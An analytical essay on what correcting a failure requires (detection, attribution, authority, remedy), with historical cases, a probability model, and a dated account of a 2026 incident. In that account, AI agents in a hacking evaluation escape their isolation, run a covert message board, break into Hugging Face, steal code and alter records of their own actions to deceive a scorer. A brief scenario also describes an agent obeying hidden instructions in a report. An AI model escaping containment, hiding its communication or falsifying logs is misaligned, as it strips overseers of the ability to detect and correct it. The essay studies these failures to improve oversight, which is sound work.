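# Detection, attribution, authority and remedy: the four things needed to correct a failure

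## Learning from failure and what it requires

People make most technologies safer by running them, studying what goes wrong and changing the design or the rules so that it does not happen again. Aviation, railways and chemical manufacture all owe part of their present safety to accident investigations. To correct a failure, somebody has to notice the harm (detection), trace it to a cause (attribution), have the power to order a change (authority) and still have the means to make one (remedy). These conditions are easy to overlook while they hold. The four-part scheme combines divisions that engineers, lawyers and computer-security specialists drew up separately for their own purposes, and no single standard work sets it out.

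### Fly-fix-fly

Aviation engineers call the simplest form of the method fly-fix-fly. Before the 1940s, according to the textbook chapter *The History of System Safety*, designers built an aircraft with the best knowledge they had, pilots flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed, the designers corrected the problem, and pilots flew it again. Early designers had little choice, because experiment is the only way to learn about a technology before the science behind it exists, as the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2020) points out in *Safety III*.

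The method made flying safer in steps. Investigators worked out the cause of an accident, designers addressed it, and the fix eventually became part of standards, codes of practice and regulations. The last step probably did the most good, because it applied the lesson of one crash to manufacturers that had never had such a crash. The textbook chapter adds that the approach worked best with "low, slow aircraft", probably because their crashes killed few people, left wreckage to examine and did little harm compared with what investigators learned from them.

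How much accident investigation has contributed to modern air safety is debatable. Leveson says aircraft accident rates peaked in the 1970s, long after the fly-fix-fly era, and credits the decline since then to many things besides investigation, including conservative design, better cockpits, regulation and near-miss reporting. In her 2026 paper *Safety-III*, she goes further and argues that after-the-fact accident analysis has never been the prevailing approach in any industry. This seems to conflict with her earlier remark that fly-fix-fly was common in the first years of aviation, but the two claims are compatible if the method dominated briefly at first and then supplemented prevention.

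### Why missile engineers gave it up

The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) traces doubts about fly-fix-fly to two 1946 papers, by Amos Wood and William Stieglitz. Stieglitz argued that manufacturers must design safety into an aeroplane just as they design in performance and stability. Later losses supported his argument. By Leveson's figures, the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and 8,547 people died in them. Pilot error was the usual explanation, but many aeronautical engineers did not believe it.

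Ballistic missiles had no pilots to blame for accidents. In the 1950s the Air Force was in such a hurry to field them that it built missiles and silos while it was still testing the design and training the crews, and it accepted that it would have to pay for changes later. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet of 71 missiles becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos during operational tests. The investigations found serious deficiencies, but correcting them would have cost too much. The Air Force instead retired the whole weapon after less than two years of service, though it was meant to last at least ten, and hurried its successor, Minuteman, into service.

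Leveson writes that fly-fix-fly had reduced repeat accidents with identical causes, but that the Department of Defense came to see it as too costly and, for nuclear weapons, unacceptable. The method can prevent a repeat only after a first accident, and with nuclear weapons even one is intolerable. Cost became a bigger problem even for ordinary aircraft. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, the service had more than 10 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in the mid-1950s and lost around $100 million a year. By the late 1980s the rate was below 2, yet annual losses were approaching $1 billion. Part of that rise is presumably inflation, but each aircraft had also become far more expensive, so learning from each accident cost more.

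System safety replaced the fly-fix-fly approach with what the Air Force Safety Agency calls "identify-analyze-control". Its practitioners list a system's hazards, meaning the states that can lead to a loss, while the system is still being designed, and then eliminate or control them. The Air Force opened a system safety office for ballistic missiles in 1960, and in 1969 the Department of Defense published MIL-STD-882, a safety standard for all the services.

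Successful prevention is hard to learn from because, as Stieglitz noted in 1946, when an accident does not happen, nobody can prove that a particular design feature prevented it. The handbook compares two Navy fighters. The F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, and the F-14, whose airframe had such a programme, had 5.77. The agency warns that the two aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and operating conditions, so the comparison is suggestive at best, and a crash provides much clearer evidence.

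Fly-fix-fly is also still used wherever developers improve a product mainly by using it. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, object to its use as proof that self-driving cars are safe. The proof holds only if engineers have correctly diagnosed the root cause of nearly every failure on the road, which is hard when the fix consists of retraining a machine-learning model. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the miles driven before it no longer count as evidence of safety. And if there are a great many kinds of dangerous situation, each of them rare, test driving will miss most of them. The chemical industry reached a similar limit earlier. Leveson writes that before the Second World War it was small and slow enough to learn by experience, but as plants grew larger and more complex, trial and error became less informative and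 its failures more harmful.

### Severe failures and failures that disable correction

The missile engineers objected to the size of the harm. Whether people can still learn and act after a failure is a separate matter.

Suppose an airliner crashes and kills everyone on board. Investigators recover the flight recorders and find a cracked part, and the regulator orders every airline to replace it. The failure is severe, but it leaves the capacity to correct intact. Now suppose a fault in a utility's billing software overcharges a few hundred customers by small sums and also erases the transaction records. The harm is minor, but nobody can establish what happened, so the fault goes uncorrected. The billing fault is a correction-disabling failure, which is one that removes at least one component of the capacity to correct, regardless of its immediate harm.

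Some failures are both severe and hard to correct. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in 2014 with 239 people aboard, and Leveson cites it as an accident whose cause investigators may never find. The loss is well known and regulators keep their powers, but they have no known cause to act on. A nuclear war could destroy the investigators, governments and industries needed for any repair. At that extreme, severity and the loss of correction go together. In less extreme cases one can occur without the other, but the usual ways of ranking risk follow severity and leave out whether a failure can be corrected. The hazard categories that the Air Force Safety Agency describes run from negligible to catastrophic according to injury and damage, and a 1977 revision of MIL-STD-882 added probability. The billing fault would rank near the bottom on those scales.

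### The four components

Each component has a definition and a plain question that tests for it.

- *Detection*: someone learns that harm, or a departure from what people intended, is occurring. Does anyone know?
- *Attribution*: someone traces the harm to its cause well enough to choose a fix that works. Do they know why?
- *Authority*: someone who knows of the problem has the recognised power to order a change, and can use it. May they act?
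- *Remedy*: people have the practical means to stop the harm, to reverse or repair it, and to prevent its return. Can they fix it?

Attribution requires investigators to understand only enough of an accident's causal history to pick a fix that will hold. Authority counts only if its holder can exercise it in practice. Remedy includes containment, which means stopping a harm from continuing or spreading. Containment can sometimes go ahead without attribution. For example, an operator can shut down a leaking plant before anyone knows which seal failed.

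American railroads in the late nineteenth century show that a failure can persist when only some of the components are present. Workers had to step between cars to couple them, and Leveson reports that coupling accidents killed 16,000 of them and crippled 170,000 in the seven years from 1888 to 1894. Accidents on that scale were easy to detect. A remedy also existed, since *Scientific American* wrote in 1896 that inventors had demonstrated automatic coupling twenty years before. But managers blamed careless workers and concluded that they could only tell them to take more care. The workers had no power to order new equipment. Congress used its power to do so in 1893, and by 1896 the death rate had fallen by 35 per cent. For two decades, nobody both able and willing to act had attributed the accidents correctly. Correction needs all the components together, so its probability is roughly the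 product of their probabilities and its delay is roughly the sum of their delays.

The managers had a financial reason to blame workers for accidents, even wrongly. Under the common law of the time, an American employer owed an injured worker nothing if the worker or a colleague had contributed to the accident, and management carried out most of the investigations. States then began to pass workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. The courts struck down the first, which New York passed in 1908, but a similar Wisconsin law of 1911 survived and the other states followed. Leveson dates the organised industrial safety movement from that change. The laws removed the incentive to blame workers, but they did not make anyone better at investigating accidents.

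### Earlier schemes

Spacecraft engineers use a sequence called fault detection, isolation and recovery. Onboard software flags an abnormal reading, narrows the fault down to one unit, and switches to a backup or puts the craft into a safe mode while controllers on the ground study the data. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) gives a more general version for what she calls active controls, which are safeguards that must act to protect. They need detection, measurement, diagnosis and response, all completed before the loss occurs. Spacecraft designers decide before launch that the software may switch to the backup, so nobody has to authorize the switch when a fault occurs.

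Control theory has a broader list of requirements. Leveson writes that controlling any process requires a goal, the ability to affect the system, a model of it, and the ability to observe its state. These conditions go back to the cybernetician Ross Ashby, and Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013) use a close variant for safety management. Observing the state corresponds to detection, and being able to affect the system corresponds to remedy. The model corresponds only partly to attribution, because it must represent the system's present state and the likely effect of each action as well as the causes of past harm. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* had a goal and could steer his ship, but he left the mooring with the car deck doors open because he believed they were shut. A goal has no counterpart among the four components, which presuppose an agreement on what counts as harm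 that may not exist in a political dispute.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, using a risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He finds that none of the four was adequately met. The system used illegitimate inputs to inform decisions, had no model of what a false accusation does to a household, and had no safeguards. He also argues that the families should have had proper legal protection when they disagreed with the verdict, but he treats this protection as a constraint the designers would have added if their model had been better. The families' power to object would then depend on the foresight of the designers whose system they were contesting, which is a good reason to treat authority as a separate requirement.

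Lawyers and sociologists start from the injured person. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980-81), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divide the development of a legal dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. A person first perceives an experience as an injury, then holds somebody responsible for it, then takes the grievance to that party and asks for a remedy. Naming is close to detection. Blaming is narrower than attribution because it means finding a party at fault, whereas a corroded pipe may have a cause that engineers can fix even though nobody is to blame. Claiming covers both authority and remedy, since the injured person is asking someone else who has the power and the means to put things right. The remedy is often compensation, which can leave the cause of the injury in place.

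Felstiner and colleagues call their own stages subjective, unstable and incomplete. Their original scheme was linear, but *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use or cite their framework, treats the process as one that can return to earlier stages. The same caution applies to the four components, which need not occur in order.

The most recent scheme, in the *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute, rates AI systems on two criteria. Observability is the ability to detect and analyse an incident, and controllability is the ability to contain it, remove its cause and recover. Both follow the stages of a US government guide to cybersecurity incidents. Together, the two criteria sort systems into four quadrants. For example, operators who can control a system but not observe it may take excessive countermeasures,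 such as shutting everything down, because they cannot tell which part is at fault.

Observability in this sense combines detection with attribution, but one of the institute's own hypothetical scenarios shows that the two can need different solutions. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps through software tools, reads an external report containing hidden instructions and orders an unauthorised shipment at night. Staff notice after the goods have gone. The developer says the model is normal, the provider says the command was unexpected, and the investigation stalls. An alarm in the warehouse might solve the company's detection problem, but solving its attribution problem requires a record of what the agent read and did.

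| Scheme | Detection | Attribution | Authority | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection, isolation and recovery | Detection | Isolation | Settled in the design | Recovery |
| Four conditions for control | Ability to observe | Model, in part | No separate place | Ability to act |
| Naming, blaming, claiming | Naming | Blaming, where someone is at fault | Claiming, as an appeal to whoever holds it | Claiming, as a request |
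| Observability and controllability | Observability | Observability | No separate place | Controllability |

Authority is usually implicit in the engineering schemes because they describe control loops, where the valve moves when the signal arrives. Organisations respond less reliably, as practising safety engineers know. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, the 1984 revision of MIL-STD-882 named authority to carry out safety tasks "through all levels of management" as one of four elements of an effective programme.

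Legal procedure has the opposite weakness. A court begins with a claim, so it takes for granted that somebody noticed an injury. Felstiner and colleagues added naming to their scheme because sociologists of law had neglected what happens before a dispute reaches a formal institution. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a response to this line of work, warns that even research designed to fill that gap will miss many injuries, because no survey, however good, can record an injury that nobody perceived.

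## How the four components combine

A small probability model shows how much a weakness in one component limits what the other three can achieve, and gives a rough way to decide which component to improve.

### The chain model

Suppose the same kind of failure happens many times. Detection succeeds in a share *d* of the cases. Attribution succeeds in a share *a* of the cases detected, authority in a share *s* (for standing) of the cases traced, and remedy in a share *r* of the cases that remain. The probability of correction is then

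*P* = *d* × *a* × *s* × *r*

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds even if the components influence one another, provided each share counts only the cases that got through the earlier steps. For attribution, an accident investigator's files meet this condition because they contain only accidents that somebody noticed, so the proportion with an established cause is an estimate of *a*. The files don't help estimate *d*, because they omit the failures that nobody noticed.

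If, to use invented values, detection is 0.9, attribution 0.5, authority 0.8 and remedy 0.9, their product is 0.324, so people correct about 32 per cent of failures. With all four at 0.9 they would still correct only about 66 per cent, and to reach 90 per cent they would need each component at about 0.974. The product also cannot exceed the value of the weakest component. As long as attribution stays at 0.5, people can correct at most half of failures, even if detection, authority and remedy are perfect.

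### Which component to improve

In the example, raising attribution from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.065 to the probability of correction, while raising detection from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.036.

Reliability engineers call the rate of gain a component's Birnbaum importance, after the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum, who proposed it in 1969. It is the derivative of the system's probability of working with respect to the component's. In a chain, this equals the product of the other components' probabilities, so for attribution it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648.

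| Component | Value | Birnbaum importance | Gain from adding 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.360 | 0.036 |
| Attribution | 0.5 | 0.648 | 0.065 |
| Authority | 0.8 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Remedy | 0.9 | 0.360 | 0.036 |

If the four steps succeed or fail independently, 0.648 is the share of failures in which detection, authority and remedy are all in place, so that attribution alone determines whether the failure is corrected. A component's importance depends only on the values of the other components, so the weakest component in a chain always has the highest importance.

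The weakest component is not always the best place to spend money. A point of attribution is worth 1.8 points of detection here (0.9 divided by 0.5), so detection is the better buy if a point of attribution costs more than 1.8 times as much. The weakest component also loses its advantage if improvements are proportional, because raising any of the four by a tenth of its own value raises *P* by a tenth.

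Birnbaum importance can mislead badly when more than one component is missing. If only remedy is zero, the other three components correctly have an importance of zero, since detecting a failure earlier doesn't help if nobody can fix it. But if attribution and remedy are both zero, all four components have an importance of zero, because restoring either one leaves the other missing. Someone who tested improvements one at a time would conclude that nothing was worth doing, even though restoring both could make correction possible again.

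### Delay and repeated attempts

A correction also has to arrive in time. Write *t* for the time each step takes and *T* for the time from the start of the harm until it becomes irreversible. The condition is

*t*<sub>d</sub> + *t*<sub>a</sub> + *t*<sub>s</sub> + *t*<sub>r</sub> < *T*

A chemical leak might ruin a reservoir after ten days. If the water company takes five days to notice the leak, three to find the pipe, two to reach a decision and one to close the valve, every component has worked, but the reservoir is lost because the four steps took eleven days. Saving a day helps equally at any step, whereas when the components' probabilities of success are multiplied together, the benefit of raising one by a point depends on the other three. The longest delay deserves attention mainly because it can usually be shortened the most.

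Delay affects the probability of correcting a failure, because people can often try more than once. Repeated attempts are how fly-fix-fly made aircraft safer, even though early investigators must often have got the cause wrong. If one attempt succeeds with probability 0.324 and the attempts are independent, two attempts succeed with probability 0.543 and five with probability 0.859. Suppose the harm becomes irreversible after four weeks and each attempt takes ten days, which leaves time for two. Raising the probability of attribution by 0.1 increases the chance of success within the four weeks from 0.543 to 0.626. Halving the length of an attempt helps far more, because it leaves time for five attempts and increases the chance to 0.859.

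The independence assumption is optimistic, since a team that misreads a cause once may well misread it again. The calculation also assumes that people can try again after a failed attempt, but a correction-disabling failure prevents this.

### The Hugging Face incident by date

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had intended to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest chronology. Most of its internal dates come only from OpenAI, because *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside review, did not cover the company's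 own investigation or its planned fixes.

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server that OpenAI used to distribute software packages. Others found it and replied, and the server became an unauthorised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet. Around that date an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. The team therefore took about two weeks to detect the message board and hardly any time to detect the internet access.

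Some of the activity in May escaped notice for much longer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe the site from 13 May. He found it only after the July break-in had become public. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing seemed to go further than OpenAI's report had described.

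After the team's sighting in late May, about forty days passed before 5 July, and most of that delay was a problem of authority. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the report, that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, wrote that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. Both accounts can be true, because detection requires only that someone knows, and the people who knew were in a different part of the company from those with the power to act. It is unclear whether the team could have stopped a run itself. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who may stop one, which suggests that the old rules were vague.

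On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and noticed that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among the warnings that OpenAI failed to act on.

This episode is hard to place among the four components. Detection had worked, and the staff whose advice settled the matter knew which evaluation had caused the activity. The failure fits best under attribution, because they had found the source of the activity without understanding what it meant. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, so they probably saw the alarm as a by-product. One could also argue that they understood enough but weren't willing to interrupt the test, a kind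 of failure the four components don't cover separately.

The agents' traffic overloaded the server late on 4 July. The next day, responders opened a security incident and found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. A rebuilt server went into service early on 6 July, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. About 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were back on the internet by another route, and later on 8 July they had a new message board.

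The failure here was in attribution rather than remedy. The responders' measures fixed a faulty server, as intended, but the fix could not hold because the diagnosis missed the wider problem, which was a group of agents that kept looking for ways out of their confinement and shared what they found.

The next delay, from 8 to 19 July, was in detection. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, after agents had moved deeper into the company's own systems.

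OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors with the incident's behaviour in mind. Even if it is correct, a day's warning would have helped only if attribution, authority and remedy together took less than a day. On 19 and 20 July OpenAI took about a day to go from alarm to blocking the evaluation, so it might just have acted in time, but nobody stopped the run after the alarm of 27 June.

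Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days and announced it on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but could not say which model was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. When OpenAI's own alarm went off two days later, OpenAI's staff saw no connection to the attack.

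OpenAI's responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and it reported that the name of OpenAI's server had turned up in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail in the chronology. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts the gap between the break-in and OpenAI's discovery at a week. Four days of that gap, from Hugging Face's announcement onwards, count as attribution time. The evidence was divided between the two companies, and neither could complete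 the attribution alone.

**20 to 29 July.** Getting authority to act took hardly any time at this stage, because the response involved the whole company and its executives received regular reports. Containment began on 19 and 20 July, when OpenAI stopped the evaluation and cut the research environment's network connections. By 23 July staff had reported every workload that used the model family as shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version that had seen little traffic. These nine days count as remedy, although the last delay occurred because OpenAI had not yet found that version.

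| Period in 2026 | Days | What still had to happen | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | 14 | Someone notices the message board | Detection |
| 26 May–5 July | 40 | The knowledge reaches people who can order a change | Authority, with attribution from 27 June |
| 5–8 July | 3 | Responders understand the wider cause | Attribution |
| 8–19 July | 11 | OpenAI notices the renewed activity | Detection |
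| 16–20 July | 4 | The companies link the attack to OpenAI's agents | Attribution |
| 20–29 July | 9 | OpenAI shuts down every version of the model | Remedy |

Two of the periods overlap because both companies were investigating at once. OpenAI's judgement of the early delays differs slightly between its two publications. The technical report says some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and the summary says they "should" have.

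The data theft cannot be reversed, because Hugging Face can replace a stolen credential but cannot undo the exposure of its code. The thefts began on 11 July, 46 days after the agents first reached the internet, and OpenAI understood what had happened on day 55. Saving ten days would almost certainly not have been enough at every stage, although the delay formula, read literally, implies that it would. If the responders had opened their incident ten days earlier with the same partial understanding, they would have made the same narrow repair sooner, and the agents would presumably have found another way out soon afterwards. A wrong attribution uses up a whole repair attempt, and OpenAI had time for only one before the break-in, which treated the wrong cause.

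### Can each component fail alone?

Calling these four separate components makes sense only if a failure can take away any one of them and leave the rest.

It is fairly clear that detection can be absent by itself. Between 8 and 19 July, OpenAI lacked only an alarm. It had the authority and the means to stop its own evaluation, and once an alarm sounded, its staff needed about a day to trace the problem. Attribution can also be the only component missing, as it is for flight 370. So can remedy, as it was for the Atlas F missile, whose known faults were too expensive to correct.

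Authority is harder to isolate. Suppose a waterworks technician has traced contamination to one pump and is standing beside its switch. Company rules let only a manager decide whether to shut it off, and the manager isn't answering the phone. The technician knows the cause and is able to shut off the pump, and lacks only the authority to do it.

Permission and means are harder to separate in software. An engineer whose account lacks the right to stop a program cannot stop it, however good the reason, so the same setting removes both authority and remedy. In organisations, different people may still hold the two. An executive may order a shutdown without having the access to carry it out, and an engineer may have the access but no right to decide. Outsiders usually have both or neither. Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but it had neither the right nor the access to shut down an evaluation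 at OpenAI.

Each component can be missing while the others remain, so the four are distinct. They may still be correlated, and the objections below are mostly about how they affect one another.

### Containment without attribution

People often stop a harm before they understand it, so attribution may not be necessary to correct a failure. By the time Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it had closed the intruder's entry point, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. To do this, it needed to know how the intruder had entered, but not who the intruder was.

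In the model, containment requires every component except attribution. With the same values as before, its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, twice the probability of full correction. This equals the Birnbaum importance of attribution, because both are the probability that the other three components are in place.

OpenAI's new rules use the shorter chain, so responders no longer have to understand what is going on before they act. When a monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, they have to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June, when the responders knew the alarm was genuine but let the agents continue.

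Containment without attribution tends to stop more of the system than necessary, which is expensive. OpenAI locked away a whole family of models, paused some of its other training, and admits to "significant cost and delays to frontier research". False alarms are similarly expensive, and a company that pauses its work whenever it is unsure may soon come under pressure to pause less readily.

Containment may also protect only the party that does it. Hugging Face secured its own systems, but the source of the attack was still running, and the agents went on attacking OpenAI's infrastructure until 19 July. Containment may also end too soon. It has to start before the harm becomes irreversible and last until investigators find the cause. OpenAI's containment started in time, on 5 July, six days before the thefts began, but OpenAI resumed evaluations on 7 July, before anyone had understood the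 wider problem.

Attribution isn't needed to stop a harm, as the objection says. But correction as defined here also includes preventing the harm from recurring, and for that people have to either know the cause or give up the whole system, as the Air Force did with the Atlas F.

### Authority to investigate

People often need authority to detect a failure or trace its cause, even though authority comes third in the chain, after detection and attribution. A factory inspector who is allowed to enter without notice can find hazards that no worker has reported, and an investigator who can demand records can trace causes that a bystander cannot.

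Attribution sometimes depends on authority, even though authority comes later in the chain. After the Hugging Face incident, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, set out what outside investigators would need to find root causes. According to The Decoder, the list includes being able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. METR also thinks it would help to run experiments that remove part of the data and show how the model's behaviour changes. Only the developer can grant this access, either voluntarily or because a government compels it to. Without that access, even skilled outsiders can do little about attribution.

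Decisions about monitoring can also determine, long before a failure occurs, how likely it is to be detected. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* article about two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously. If the account is accurate, detection was weak in July partly because the people with authority had decided months earlier not to strengthen it.

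This can change which component is most worth improving. In the worked example, adding 0.1 to authority raises the probability of correction by 0.041. Suppose the same reform also lets investigators demand records, which raises attribution from 0.5 to 0.55. The probability of correction then rises from 0.324 to 0.401, a gain of 0.077. Raising attribution directly by 0.1 would add only 0.065, so the authority reform is now the better investment, even though attribution is the weakest component.

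The formula still holds, because its third term covers only the power to order a change once somebody knows the cause. Powers to investigate affect the result through *d* and *a*. But Birnbaum importance measures the effect of changing one term while the others stay fixed, and reforming authority usually changes the others too. The importance figure for authority is therefore probably too low.

### Control instead of a chain

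Leveson makes a more fundamental objection in *Engineering a Safer World*, where she rejects explaining accidents as chains of events. The analyst largely chooses where a chain begins, and an accident can happen in a complex system even when every part did what its designers intended. She treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines are supposed to keep a system within safe limits, and they fail when their instructions are wrong or late, or when their model of the system no longer matches its state.

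Much of the Hugging Face incident fits her description. The on-call staff answered the alarm of 27 June and investigated it. The July responders found and repaired the damaged server, and the evaluations then resumed. None of these people neglected an obvious duty. But the responders evidently believed that the agents were isolated from one another, as the designers had intended, although another team had seen weeks earlier that they were not. There was no channel between the two groups. A diagram of the four components would omit this channel because it lies between detection and authority.

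Leveson's criticism applies most strongly to a chain that claims to explain why the harm occurred. The four-part chain only lists what people need after something has gone wrong, and the list would be the same even if the accident had come from interactions with no single starting point. Her own list for active controls starts with detection and ends with response, so she evidently accepts that a response has stages.

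Two parts of the objection remain. First, handovers between components can fail even when each component is sound, and an analyst who assesses the four components separately may overlook them. The formula can account for these failures only if *s* counts the cases in which the person who knows can reach the person who decides. Second, Leveson stresses that cost and schedule pressure pushes organisations towards danger gradually and in many places at once. A rushed testing programme has less monitoring, gives investigators less time, and makes staff more reluctant to stop a run. These problems worsen together, and multiplying four separate estimates hides their common cause.

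### When the components are correlated

A single event can damage several components at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to alter the records of their own actions, to deceive the program they expected to score them. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations, all small, in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. Better forgeries would have made the agents harder to catch and their actions harder to trace. The agents could also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, which, according to Axios, included credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. Someone who misused those credentials might have disabled the monitoring that the whole response depended on.

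Even when the four components are correlated, the probability of correction cannot exceed that of the weakest component, and it is zero if any component is missing. The product of the four probabilities is also exact if each one counts only the cases that passed the earlier steps. The product goes wrong when someone estimates the probabilities separately, from different sets of cases.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's activity logs are complete in 80 per cent of failures and damaged in the rest. With complete logs, staff notice a failure with probability 0.95 and could trace its cause with probability 0.9. With damaged logs, those probabilities fall to 0.2 and 0.1. Across all failures, the average probability is 0.80 for detection and 0.74 for attribution. Multiplying these averages gives 0.592, but the true probability that staff both notice and trace a failure is 0.688.

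Staff notice and trace more failures than the average rates suggest, because poor detection and poor attribution tend to occur in the same cases, which leaves more cases with neither problem. But when the logs are damaged, staff notice and trace only 2 per cent of failures, and correcting the rest would require fixing both detection and attribution.

The ranking by Birnbaum importance is distorted most. Suppose a better alarm picked up half of the unnoticed failures at random, raising detection from 0.8 to 0.9. Four-fifths of the unnoticed failures have damaged logs, so staff could trace only 26 per cent of the newly detected ones, and the combined probability would rise by 0.026. An analyst who assumed that staff would trace 86 per cent of them, as they do with the failures they already notice, would expect a gain of 0.086, more than three times as large. The best investment in this example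 is in protecting the logs, which are not one of the four components. If the logs were always complete, the combined probability would rise from 0.688 to 0.855.

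## Detection: noticing that harm is happening

Even when a log is complete, harm goes undetected until somebody reads the log and recognises that something is wrong. Detection therefore has several steps, and any of them can fail.

### How a harm becomes a signal

Someone first has to observe the harm. They need a baseline, an idea of what normally happens, to recognise the harm as unusual. They then have to report it, and someone who can use the report has to read it.

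Suppose a nurse on a surgical ward sees four infected wounds in one week. She knows the ward usually has about one a month, so she fills in a form, and the hospital's infection team reads it the next morning. If the hospital sent patients home two days after surgery, the infections would develop at home and the nurse would never see them. If she were new to the job, she might think four a week was normal. Experienced staff can also miss a rise that happens slowly over several years, because each month looks much like the one before. A nurse who recognises the problem may still not report it if she expects to be blamed or if the form takes an hour to fill in. If she does report it, the form may go unread until Monday.

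Four steps that each work 90 per cent of the time will together produce a signal in about 66 per cent of cases. Adding a second, independent observer that also detects 66 per cent of cases raises the total to 88 per cent. Hugging Face was a second observer in July 2026, when it noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The benefit shrinks if both observers have the same baseline, because whatever looks normal to one will look normal to the other.

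### The rule of three

Even a perfect observer learns little from seeing no harm in a small number of cases. If the true rate of a harm is *p*, the probability of seeing no case in *n* independent exposures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing, set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

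For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a drug company tests a medicine on 3,000 patients and sees no case of liver failure, the true rate may be as high as 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the medicine, up to 1,000 of them could suffer liver failure. By the same rule, the company would have to test about 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000.

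The rule assumes that the observers would recognise every case. If they recognise only one in ten, the limit rises to 30/*n*. The rule also assumes that the people in the test resemble the people who will use the product. A trial without pregnant women provides no evidence about harm during pregnancy, however many patients it includes.

### Thalidomide and Vioxx

The West German company Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative from 1957, and many women took it for nausea in early pregnancy. It caused severe birth defects, most conspicuously phocomelia, in which a baby's hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk. The base rate of phocomelia, meaning how often it occurs without the suspected cause, is so low that most obstetricians would never expect to see a case. In 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, and Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, separately noticed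 runs of malformed babies and connected them with the drug. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that November.

When a defect is rare, even two cases are informative. Suppose a defect normally affects 1 birth in 100,000 and an obstetrician delivers 500 babies a year. The probability of seeing two cases in a year by chance is about 1 in 80,000, so a doctor who sees two has good reason to suspect a cause. Even so, thalidomide had been on sale for four years by the time doctors linked it to birth defects, and the usual estimate is that about 10,000 children worldwide were born with defects. Most doctors had seen one case or none, and West Germany had no national register of birth defects to combine their cases.

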